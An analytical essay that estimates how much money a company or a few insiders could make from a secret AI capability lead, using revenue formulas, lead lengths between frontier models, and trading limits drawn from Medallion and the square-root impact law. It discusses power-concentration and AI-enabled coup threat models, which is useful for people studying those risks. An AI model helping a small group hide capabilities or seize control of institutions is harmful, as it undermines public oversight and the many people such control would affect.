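# How much money a secret AI lead could make before rivals catch up

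## What the question asks and how to calculate an answer

A secret AI lead is an AI capability that is clearly beyond any rival's and unknown to outsiders. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. They usually earn money by selling access to them, through subscriptions or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software call the model. Every such model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it. During that time the company, or some of the people in it, could use the model for their own profit. How much they could make before rivals caught up depends on how long the lead lasts, how soon the earnings start, how fast they grow and how much the market can absorb.

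The sum matters mainly for what it could buy. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways AI might leave the important decisions to a very small group. The group might use AI to seize existing institutions, the public might lose its ability to understand events and act together, or the group might become rich enough to influence institutions or bypass them. Only the last path depends on money, though 80,000 Hours expects the paths to reinforce one another. A fortune gives the group real power, as the term is used here, only if it brings control of compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), political decisions or physical force, and that control lasts after the lead has ended.

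### What counts as a secret lead

An unreleased model does not always give its owner a secret lead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be performing tasks and generating value, which excludes tools still under development. A model can meet both definitions and still give its owner no lead if a rival has an equally good model in internal use. A company may also announce a model but withhold it, so that its lead is private but publicly known.

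The lead window is the time from first having the capability until a rival matches it, which can differ from the time between training and release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues note. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* adds that OpenAI kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months, and that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training. These delays show only when the public got each model, and a rival might have matched it earlier or needed many more months. They still suggest that the relevant windows last months, and two, six and twelve months cover a useful range.

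The definition of a secret lead must also specify who doesn't know about it. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, developers file confidential risk summaries and quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for checking them independently. A state office may therefore have some information about a model that competitors and investors know nothing about. For an estimate of earnings, what competitors and investors know matters most, because a rival who learns that something is possible can redirect its research towards it, and a trader who suspects an opponent is better informed can stop trading with them.

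The need for secrecy limits how a company could make money from the capability. It could trade in financial markets, which requires no customers, or sell software products and contract work, which customers can buy without seeing the model that produced them. It could not sell access to the model itself, as AI companies ordinarily do, because that would reveal the capability on the first day.

### A company and a few insiders

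The lead may be held by a whole company or by a few people within one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could come to hold it. Executives could demand exclusive access to the newest capabilities, citing security or productivity, and in the extreme case one person might command millions of copies of a system. Stix and colleagues mention a smaller-scale case, in which a rogue employee abuses privileged access for private ends.

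The company and the insiders have the same model but differ in almost everything else they need to make money with it. The company has cash and owns or rents large amounts of compute, while insiders have their savings. Much of an AI executive's wealth may be in company shares, which are hard to spend while the company remains private. Insiders are also limited by compute, because a model can do only as much work as the available chips can run. Any chips the company uses to make money with the model must be taken from research or paying customers.

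A hypothetical example shows how much starting capital matters. Suppose a company starts trading with $10 billion and a few insiders start with $10 million, and both double their money every three months, a rate far above ordinary investment returns. After nine months, the company has $80 billion and the insiders have $80 million. The insiders would need ten doublings from their starting amount to reach the company's initial $10 billion, which would take two and a half years, longer than any of the windows considered here.

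This comparison overstates what the company could earn, however. Each route has a capacity, which is the most it can earn in a year however good the AI is, and a large holder reaches that limit sooner. For example, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Someone who knew every right answer in that market could still win no more than the other side had staked. That sum might change an insider's life but would hardly show in the accounts of a large AI company. Stock, bond and currency markets are much deeper, but they also have limits, which the records of the most successful trading firms help to estimate.

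The company and insider cases also differ in who keeps the money. A company's income has to cover salaries, chips and electricity, and its shareholders have a claim on what remains. Insiders keep what they make after their own costs. The dividing line is control of the company's money, so a chief executive who can direct its treasury as well as its model belongs in the company case, even when acting almost alone.

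### The claims to test

The largest figure in the literature comes from Forethought, where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that AI well beyond today's could generate "trillions of dollars in revenues and investments". They reason that roughly half of world output, about $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and that a similar share might go to AI if it surpassed people at the vast majority of tasks. Automating office and other cognitive work alone might bring in tens of trillions.

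No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, or about $1 trillion, according to 80,000 Hours. "Trillions" in revenue would therefore put an AI developer well above every existing firm. 80,000 Hours expects much lower revenues at first, because the economy takes time to absorb AI, and expects investors to supply large sums in the meantime against later income. A secret lead of a few months would fall within that slow early period, and investors can hardly fund a capability they haven't heard of. The claim is a reasonable guess about what widely used, superhuman AI might eventually earn, but not an estimate of what a hidden model could earn by the end of its first year.

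Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI and the economy, made a claim closer to the secret case. In a March 2026 social media post, which gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) reproduces, he argued that financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that this "beats charging for API access". He therefore expected the first laboratory to have one to "keep it quiet for as long as they could".

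The post predicts behaviour and ranks the ways to make money, but only the ranking can be calculated. The argument for trading has some merit, because better forecasts earn money in markets, trading needs no sales force, and profits can arrive within days. But "almost by definition" shows only that the AI would find good trades. The profit also depends on how much money the holder has to invest and how far its own orders would move the price against it, an effect traders call market impact. Mollick gave no figure, so the test is whether trading would earn more than the alternatives over a few months.

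Stix and colleagues make the third claim, that revenue from selling licences to advanced AI "may quickly pale" beside what a company could gain by using the systems itself. Their main example is AI research, where a company that now has hundreds of researchers might command the equivalent of tens of millions and so pull further ahead. They add that a company also has a competitive reason not to sell its best model, because rivals could use it to catch up.

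Much of the gain in their argument comes at first as a better model or a longer lead, rather than as money. A company that devoted all its compute to research could finish the year with less cash than a rival that sold subscriptions. The research increases earnings only if the improved model makes money before the window closes or keeps the window open longer. The calculation can represent the first effect as faster growth and the second as a later end date.

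### Why the existing model does not give a sum

No one has published a measurement of what a secret lead would earn. The closest formal work is a simulation from the policy research institute RAND, described in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). It examines when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can) fades and when it compounds. The simulation models a leading economy and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After that, the initial advantage decays, and how the gaps change depends mainly on how they affect each other.

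The results show that the length of a lead does little on its own to determine how the gap develops. Sytsma gives four illustrative economies the same six-month head start. In one, technical progress hits a limit and the follower catches up. In another, the gap persists but stays bounded. In the third, it grows without limit because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the fourth, it also grows without limit, because the leader learns from wide use how to improve the system and spends the income on more hardware. This last case assumes AI about as productive as a human worker, so it doesn't require superhuman AI.

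A secret holder could draw on only some of this. Learning from wide use is difficult to reconcile with secrecy. Turning income into hardware is slow. Sytsma uses construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants, so even the quickest new building would open after a twelve-month window had closed. The simulation also concerns whole economies, and its output is a ratio between two incomes. A comparison with the price of a data centre requires a dollar amount, which a simpler calculation can provide.

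### The calculation

Any one route has a set-up time, *s*, during which it earns nothing. The holder has to open accounts, build a product or find clients. After that, revenue starts at a rate of *R0* dollars a year and grows exponentially at rate *g*, until it reaches the capacity of the route, *C*, and stays there. Some fraction of the revenue, the profit margin *m*, remains after costs. If *t* is the time since set-up ended, the cash that the holder has made by the end of a window of length *T* is

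cash(*T*) = *m* × ∫ min(*R0*·e^(*gt*), *C*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T* − *s*

The integral adds up revenue day by day, and "min" takes whichever is smaller, the growing revenue or the ceiling. A window shorter than the set-up time yields nothing. As long as revenue stays below the ceiling, the expression reduces to

cash(*T*) = *m* × (*R0* / *g*) × (e^(*g*(*T* − *s*)) − 1)

An invented route has an *R0* of $1 billion a year, revenue that triples every six months and a set-up time of three months. Tripling every six months makes *g* equal to 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2 a year. After two months the holder has received nothing. After six months the route has been running for three, and the holder has received about $0.33 billion in revenue. After twelve months the total is $1.9 billion, and revenue is coming in at $5.2 billion a year. A margin of 40 per cent on that total would leave about $0.76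 billion in cash at the end of the year.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter, and when.

| Revenue received by the end of | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 0 | $0.33 billion | $1.91 billion |
| Set-up takes one month | $0.09 billion | $0.68 billion | $2.96 billion |
| Set-up takes six months | 0 | 0 | $0.91 billion |
| Revenue doubles every six months instead of tripling | 0 | $0.30 billion | $1.32 billion |
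| Capacity is $3 billion a year | 0 | $0.33 billion | $1.66 billion |
| *R0* is $10 million a year | 0 | $3.3 million | $19 million |

The growth rate hardly matters in a short window. Slowing growth from tripling to doubling cuts the six-month total by a tenth, while shortening the set-up time from three months to one doubles the total. Over twelve months growth matters more, and the ceiling may also limit the total. In a window of any length, a holder who starts with a hundredth of the revenue ends with a hundredth of the cash, which is the main arithmetical reason for treating insiders separately from companies.

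The formula also puts numbers on the argument of Stix and colleagues. If research with the secret model extended the lead from twelve months to eighteen, and nothing else changed, revenue received in the example would rise from $1.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Later months bring in far more than earlier ones, provided that the market is large enough for revenue to keep growing.

The calculation also works in reverse. For the example to bring in $1 trillion within twelve months, revenue would have to start at about $520 billion a year. If it started at $1 billion a year, it would have to double roughly every 20 days for nine months. This is mathematically possible, but it shows that making trillions in a short window would take either very high starting revenue or very fast growth.

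The same expression can describe trading. *R0* is then the starting capital multiplied by the annual rate of return, and *g* is that rate of return if the trader reinvests every profit. Leverage, which is trading with borrowed money, raises both numbers, but it raises losses equally. A trader who borrows two dollars for each of their own loses everything when prices move against them by a third. Capacity again sets the ceiling, because as the fund grows, its own orders start to worsen the prices it gets.

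The formula makes two simplifications. Its margin accounts only for running costs, so a holder who spends heavily during set-up may still be at a loss when a two-month window ends. It also treats revenue as a steady flow, although real revenue arrives in lumps, when a contract pays or a trade closes. If a company pursues several routes at once, their totals can be added together as long as the same capital or chips aren't counted twice.

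### Cash, run rate, paper gains and valuation

Reports about AI companies and investment funds use several measures of money that are easy to confuse, and the measures differ widely when growth is fast. Cash is what the holder has received and can spend. Run rate is the current pace of revenue expressed per year, which companies generally calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. At the end of the invented year, the run rate is $5.2 billion, almost three times the revenue that has come in, and a headline could truthfully use the larger number.

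The run rate is a forecast of the next twelve months' revenue that assumes every month will match the latest one. That may be a fair guess for a steady business, but it is a poor one for a temporary lead, because the months it covers come after a rival has caught up. Customers may then leave, or stay and demand a lower price.

Paper gains arise mostly in trading and investment. A fund that buys shares for $1 billion and sees the price triple reports a gain of $2 billion, even though it has sold nothing. If its holding is large, selling will push the price down, so it will receive less cash than the reported value. The gain can also vanish before the sale. The fund can often borrow cash against its shares, but it must repay the loan and may have to sell at a bad time if the price falls.

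Company valuation is the measure furthest removed from spendable money. It applies the price investors paid for a few shares to all of them. If investors valued the invented company at twenty times its run rate, its valuation would be $104 billion after a year in which it took in $1.9 billion. The company could turn part of that valuation into cash by issuing new shares. Selling buyers 5 per cent of the enlarged company would raise about $5.5 billion, more than its total revenue to date. This can be an AI company's fastest source of money. But the buyers will want to know why revenue is growing so quickly, and a holder who wants to keep the lead secret cannot fully answer them.

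## How long leads have lasted, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The length of the lead window, *T* in the calculation, has to be estimated from how quickly AI companies catch up with one another. There is little public record of secret leads, but leads between released models are well documented. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has data on them going back to 2023. For two models, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, there is also some evidence of how long the developer had the model before the public knew of it.

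### How the index combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. No single benchmark can measure progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models solve nearly all of an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives each AI model a capability, *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *d*, and a slope, *a*. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

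score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 27 per cent, and one with a capability of 155 should score 73 per cent. Models at 175 and 185 would both score above 99 per cent, so the benchmark would be little use for comparing them. Epoch AI finds the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the recorded scores. It can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' results connect those benchmarks.

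The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The index draws on more than 50 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. Its main weakness is that developers can train models for particular benchmarks, which raises the models' scores more than their underlying ability.

### How long each company stayed ahead

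Epoch AI measures a lead as the number of days between the releases of a top-scoring model and the next model to beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the record as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps in capability.

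Counting by model understates how long a company stays ahead, because its own next model often ends the lead. For example, o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. A secret lead ends only when a rival catches up, so the company is the better unit. Grouping Epoch AI's scores and release dates by company gives these longer and shorter runs:

| Company | Models in first place | From | Until | Days |
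|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |

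After GPT-4, OpenAI twice held the lead for more than six months, each time with a series of models that individually led for less than 100 days. Google took first place twice and lost it within about three weeks each time.

The ranking has been too close to call since then. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and the uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide. New results also change old scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 156.6 in Epoch AI's May data, enough for first place at its release. In the June data, its score dropped to 155.1, too low for first place. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

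### How far behind the followers are

The leading companies are further ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026. An earlier analysis found a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to beat the older model's score outright. Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

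Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. The gap reached fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The figures for Chinese and open-weight models are not independent, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

In these averages, a lag of seven months means the leader had the follower's present ability seven months ago. The lead window depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two periods are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader is eight points ahead. If it has been gaining 16 points a year, it had the follower's score six months ago, but a follower gaining 12 points a year will need eight months to reach the leader's present score.

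*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) applies this distinction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. It estimates Kimi K3's ECI score at 155.5, a level that American models had passed 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. It also projects when Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. Extending Moonshot's own trend gives a date 8.6 months after that announcement, and extending the trend for the best Chinese models gives 11 months. These waits are longer than the backward lag because Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year and Anthropic 25. Both projections are based on a small number of models, and their uncertainty ranges together run from about 7 to 14 months.

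However, a secret lead ends when the first rival catches up, and that rival would probably be another leading American company. The Chinese figures are a better guide to how long the holder would stay ahead of everyone else.

### Unreleased models and the case of GPT-4

The index leaves out models that their developers have not released, unless they have published enough benchmark results. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. This affects both ends of a lead. The leader had its model before releasing it, but so did the rival that caught up:

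true lead = measured lead + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

If both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel and the measured lead is correct.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so it had the model by about September 2022. It is not publicly known how long Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before February 2024. If Anthropic also waited six months, OpenAI's true lead was just under a year. If Anthropic released its model at once, the lead was almost eighteen months. Either lead would be very long compared with later ones.

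Only the first six months of GPT-4's lead were secret. After March 2023, rivals could test the model and train their own on its answers (distillation). A company that kept its model secret would give rivals none of this help, so its lead might last longer than a public one that started at the same size. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, but an early version may be much weaker than the model a company eventually releases, so the lead may have been smaller for part of that time.

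### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a more recent case with better-documented dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not make it generally available, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Instead, it gave a limited set of partner organisations access for defensive security work. The lead was therefore secret for at most six weeks, and after that it was publicly known, though access to the model was still restricted.

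Epoch AI's ranking did not include Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place on 5 March with a score of about 158. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than a week. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, later used the published benchmark results to estimate the model's score at between 160 and 161.5. The version staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested for its report, but it probably would still have ranked above GPT-5.4 Pro.

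OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 58 days after Anthropic began using it internally. *How good is Mythos?* compares the models' published results on several benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested both companies' models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

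| Test | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: varied tasks at a computer's command line | 82.0% | 82.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| BrowseComp: finding obscure information on the web | 86.9% | 90.1% (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| CyberGym: reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 83.1% | 81.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| AISI's simulated network attack: completed attempts | 3 of 10 (newer version: 6 of 10) | 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5) |

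OpenAI had roughly matched the announced version of Mythos Preview on these tests by 23 April. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's simulation and was the first model to complete a second simulation, although ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. Anthropic had evidently kept improving the model while OpenAI caught up.

Programming may be an exception. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend in earlier models. The analysis cautions that the model may have memorised some of the solutions during training.

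On most of the shared tests, Anthropic's lead lasted at most 58 days. It was almost certainly shorter, because OpenAI would have had GPT-5.5 before releasing it. If OpenAI had used the model internally for six weeks before release, the lead would have been just over two weeks.

Anthropic's own measurements suggested a much larger jump. The company built its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and found that its models had recently improved at 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods. *How good is Mythos?* calculates that the model was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's previous trend, but only one to two months ahead of the trend across all companies. Much of the jump came from Anthropic catching up and then moving slightly ahead. Insiders could easily overestimate their lead if they judged it by comparing a new model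 with their company's last one, especially as they could not test a rival's unreleased model.

### Whether leads are getting longer

Companies may now be holding stronger models back for longer. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The July analysis of Chinese models had already suggested that American companies were withholding their best systems because of legal uncertainty about releasing them.

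Longer delays before release widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use, but not necessarily the gap between companies, which may be holding back models of similar strength. The delays also make a secret lead harder to detect, because outsiders can no longer assume that the best released model is close to the best one that exists.

A lead could also lengthen if the holder's AI speeds up its research. In April, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, partly because testing ideas also takes compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in a heavily redacted November study that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows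 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a company two months ahead worked at double speed for six months while its rivals continued at the old pace, it would finish eight months ahead, measured in months of ordinary progress. But rivals also have capable AI, and if their research speeds up equally, the lead won't grow.

There is better evidence that a lead of a given length has become more valuable. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. If progress continues at that rate, the holder of a lead would have the following advantage over a rival:

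| Length of lead | Ratio of time horizons | If the rival's model manages 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 272 hours |

The 27 hours are the longest time horizon METR found for a public model, and 272 hours are almost seven working weeks. The same lead is worth less when progress is slower. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a twelve-month lead would lengthen the time horizon less than threefold.

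The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put the ratio for a twelve-month lead between about 8 and 13. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if there is a systematic error in the human times.

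Faster progress does not by itself make leads last longer. A rival improving at the same rate closes a threefold gap in 5.7 months when horizons double every 3.6 months, but needs almost 13 months when they double every eight. The gains may also be concentrated in certain kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of progress sped up around when the first reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have benefited as much. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A tenfold advantage in software tasks might therefore produce a much smaller one in choosing investments or deciding which product to build.

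### Why two, six and twelve months

Two months is close to both the median lead of seven weeks for a single model and the upper limit of 58 days for Mythos Preview's lead on most shared tests. It fits a company with one strong new model and a close competitor, or insiders who lose their exclusive access when the company announces the model, which happened six weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Setting up could take much of that time.

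Six months is close to the length of OpenAI's two later runs in first place, which lasted 194 and 216 days, and to the time it used GPT-4 before release. OpenAI stayed ahead in those later runs by replacing its leading model before a rival could beat it. A developer with a secret lead would probably have to do the same, and so keep a large part of its compute for research instead of using all of it to make money.

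A twelve-month window is possible but unlikely. GPT-4 is the only model in the record to have led for that long, and its lead was public for most of that time. Chinese companies are projected to take 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, but the window would last that long only if every leading American rival also fell behind. A new research method that rivals couldn't easily guess, or AI that sped up only the leader's work, might produce a lead that long.

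The holder would not know in advance how long its lead would last, because its rivals' best models might also be secret. An investment that pays off only in the ninth month would therefore be a gamble on an unusually long lead, while one that pays off within weeks would be worth making in almost any case.

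## Medallion and Jane Street: how much a trading edge can earn

A trader's edge is the average profit they expect on each dollar traded, before subtracting the cost of moving the price with their own trades. A secret AI lead might provide a large edge. The best-known example of a secret edge is that of Medallion, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, the New York firm Jim Simons founded in 1982. Renaissance has kept Medallion's methods secret for more than three decades and earned very high returns with them, but it has held the fund to about $10 billion.

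### How Medallion made its money

*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches … Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that, before fees, Medallion returned an average of 66 per cent a year from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years. After fees, the average was 39 per cent, according to Institutional Investor (2025). The compound rate, at which reinvested money grows, was slightly lower. The investment blog Of Dollars And Data puts it at 62 per cent before fees and 37 per cent after for 1988 to 2021.

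Medallion's fees are up to 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits, but almost all its investors work for the firm. Simons (2008), in *Testimony of James H. Simons*, told a congressional committee that the fees move income from the firm's largest owners to its other employees. The return before fees is therefore the better measure of what the firm's people earned from their edge.

Medallion's forecasts were apparently only slightly better than chance. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. It made money by placing millions of small bets, keeping its trading costs low and borrowing heavily. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* cites government filings that put the leverage in Medallion's stock trading at four to five times its capital.

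Renaissance took years to develop its trading edge. Medallion gained 8.8 per cent in 1988, its first year, and lost 4.1 per cent in 1989. It made 56 per cent after fees in 1990, once it had switched entirely to short-term trading. The stock-trading group was reportedly losing money when Mercer and Peter Brown took it over, and they needed four years to make their system work. An AI could write and test trading software much faster than that, but it would also have to test its strategy on live prices, which arrive no faster for an AI.

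The firm protected its methods mainly by keeping its staff. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that Medallion's good ideas had lasted because so few people left and took them elsewhere. When two researchers went to a competitor in 2003, Renaissance sued, and the parties later settled. A trading edge can last longer than any AI lead on record. Strategies that a model discovered during a lead of a few months might keep making money after a rival had an equally good model, at least until that model found them too.

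### Why Renaissance kept the fund small

Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders in 1993. Simons testified that the firm decided early in the 2000s that Medallion "had grown too large", and by 2005 it had returned the capital of almost everyone outside the firm. Bloomberg reported that by 2016 Renaissance was capping Medallion at $9 billion to $10 billion and paying out profits every six months.

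The payouts are strong evidence of a limit. Whyte notes that Medallion earned more than 29 per cent after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018, yet stayed at about $10 billion. If the owners had reinvested everything at 29 per cent, they would have had almost $100 billion after nine years. They would hardly have taken the money out if they had expected the extra $90 billion to earn a similar return.

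At its full size of $10 billion, Medallion's average return comes to about $6.6 billion a year before fees. Bloomberg counted about $55 billion in profit over the fund's first 28 years. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a review of a 2019 book about Simons, gives $100 billion in trading profits since 1988. The two totals probably treat fees differently, because a fund that size could hardly have made an extra $45 billion in the roughly three years between the two counts.

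Renaissance's funds for outside investors have done much worse than Medallion. In 2018, when Medallion made 76 per cent before fees, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund made 8.5 per cent and a second fund made 3.2 per cent. Institutional Investor reports that the equities fund gained 22.7 per cent in 2024, then lost 14.4 per cent in October 2025. *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that it gained 12.65 per cent the next month, which left it up 2.34 per cent for the year. Its assets had shrunk from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion.

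The equities fund trades more slowly than Medallion and mostly bets on rising prices, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the firm had a strong reason to use Medallion's methods for outside investors' money if those methods would have worked at that scale.

### How a large trade reduces its own profit

To limit market impact, the price movement that their own orders cause, traders split a large order into many small ones, which together are known as a metaorder. The square-root law describes how the remaining cost grows. Let *Q* be the value of the whole trade, *V* the value of the stock that normally changes hands in a day, σ the stock's volatility (the typical size of its daily price movement) and *c* a constant close to 1. For each dollar traded, the cost is roughly

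cost per dollar = *c*·σ·√(*Q*/*V*)

If the trader's edge is α per dollar, the profit on the whole trade is

profit = α·*Q* − *c*·σ·*Q*·√(*Q*/*V*)

The gain grows in proportion to *Q*, and the cost grows faster, with *Q* to the power of 1.5. Profit is largest at the point where one more dollar would add as much cost as gain:

α = (3/2)·*c*·σ·√(*Q*/*V*), which gives *Q* = (4/9)·α²·*V*/(*c*²·σ²)

At this size, market impact takes two thirds of the edge, a fraction that *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) also derives for large orders under square-root impact. The trader keeps the remaining third:

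largest profit = α·*Q*/3 = (4/27)·α³·*V*/(*c*²·σ²)

Suppose $1 billion of a stock trades each day, its volatility is 2 per cent, and a trader has an edge of 0.5 per cent. With *c* equal to 1, the best trade is about $28 million and earns about $46,000. A larger trade would earn less, and a trade of $62.5 million would earn nothing. A trader with this edge and $10 billion in capital would have to find hundreds of other trades to invest the rest.

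Profit grows with the cube of the edge but only in direct proportion to volume. Doubling the edge to 1 per cent raises the profit on the same stock eightfold, to $370,000, whereas doubling the volume instead would only double it. This gives a mathematical basis to the argument that a far better AI would make far more money, provided the law still holds for such large edges.

### How well the law fits real markets

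Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the most thorough test of the law in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysing the orders of every trading account in all the frequently traded stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated consecutive orders in the same direction from one account as parts of a single large trade, and measured how the price moved. If the law is right, the price movement should grow with the square root of trade size, an exponent of 0.5. The average exponent was 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. The exponent varied between stocks barely more than it would by chance if its true value were 0.5 for every stock.

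American evidence is broadly similar. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed 1,012 large orders in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. This was a small test of one stock, and the exponent's range was 0.32 to 0.66. *Beyond the square root* (2014) used several million orders in American shares and found evidence that a logarithmic curve describes the cost better.

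The law fits best for orders between about 0.1 and 10 per cent of a day's volume, according to *Co-impact* (2018). For smaller orders, the price movement is closer to proportional to order size. *Crossover from linear to square-Root market impact* (2018) also finds this pattern in about 8 million orders. The upper limit matters more for a trader with a very large edge, because with *c* equal to 1, the most profitable trade exceeds 10 per cent of daily volume once the edge is more than about half the stock's volatility.

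The value of *c* is less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders, and the Apple study found 0.69. These values measure how far the price has moved by the end of the order, but the trader buys most of the shares before then, so the average cost is lower. *Market Impact* (2022), a review of earlier research, reports that the square-root pattern holds throughout an order, which would make the average cost two thirds of the final movement. That would reduce the 0.84 for the Tokyo stocks to about 0.56. But the trader must also close the position, and if closing costs as much as opening, the total is about 1.1. A value of 1 is therefore reasonable for a complete trade.

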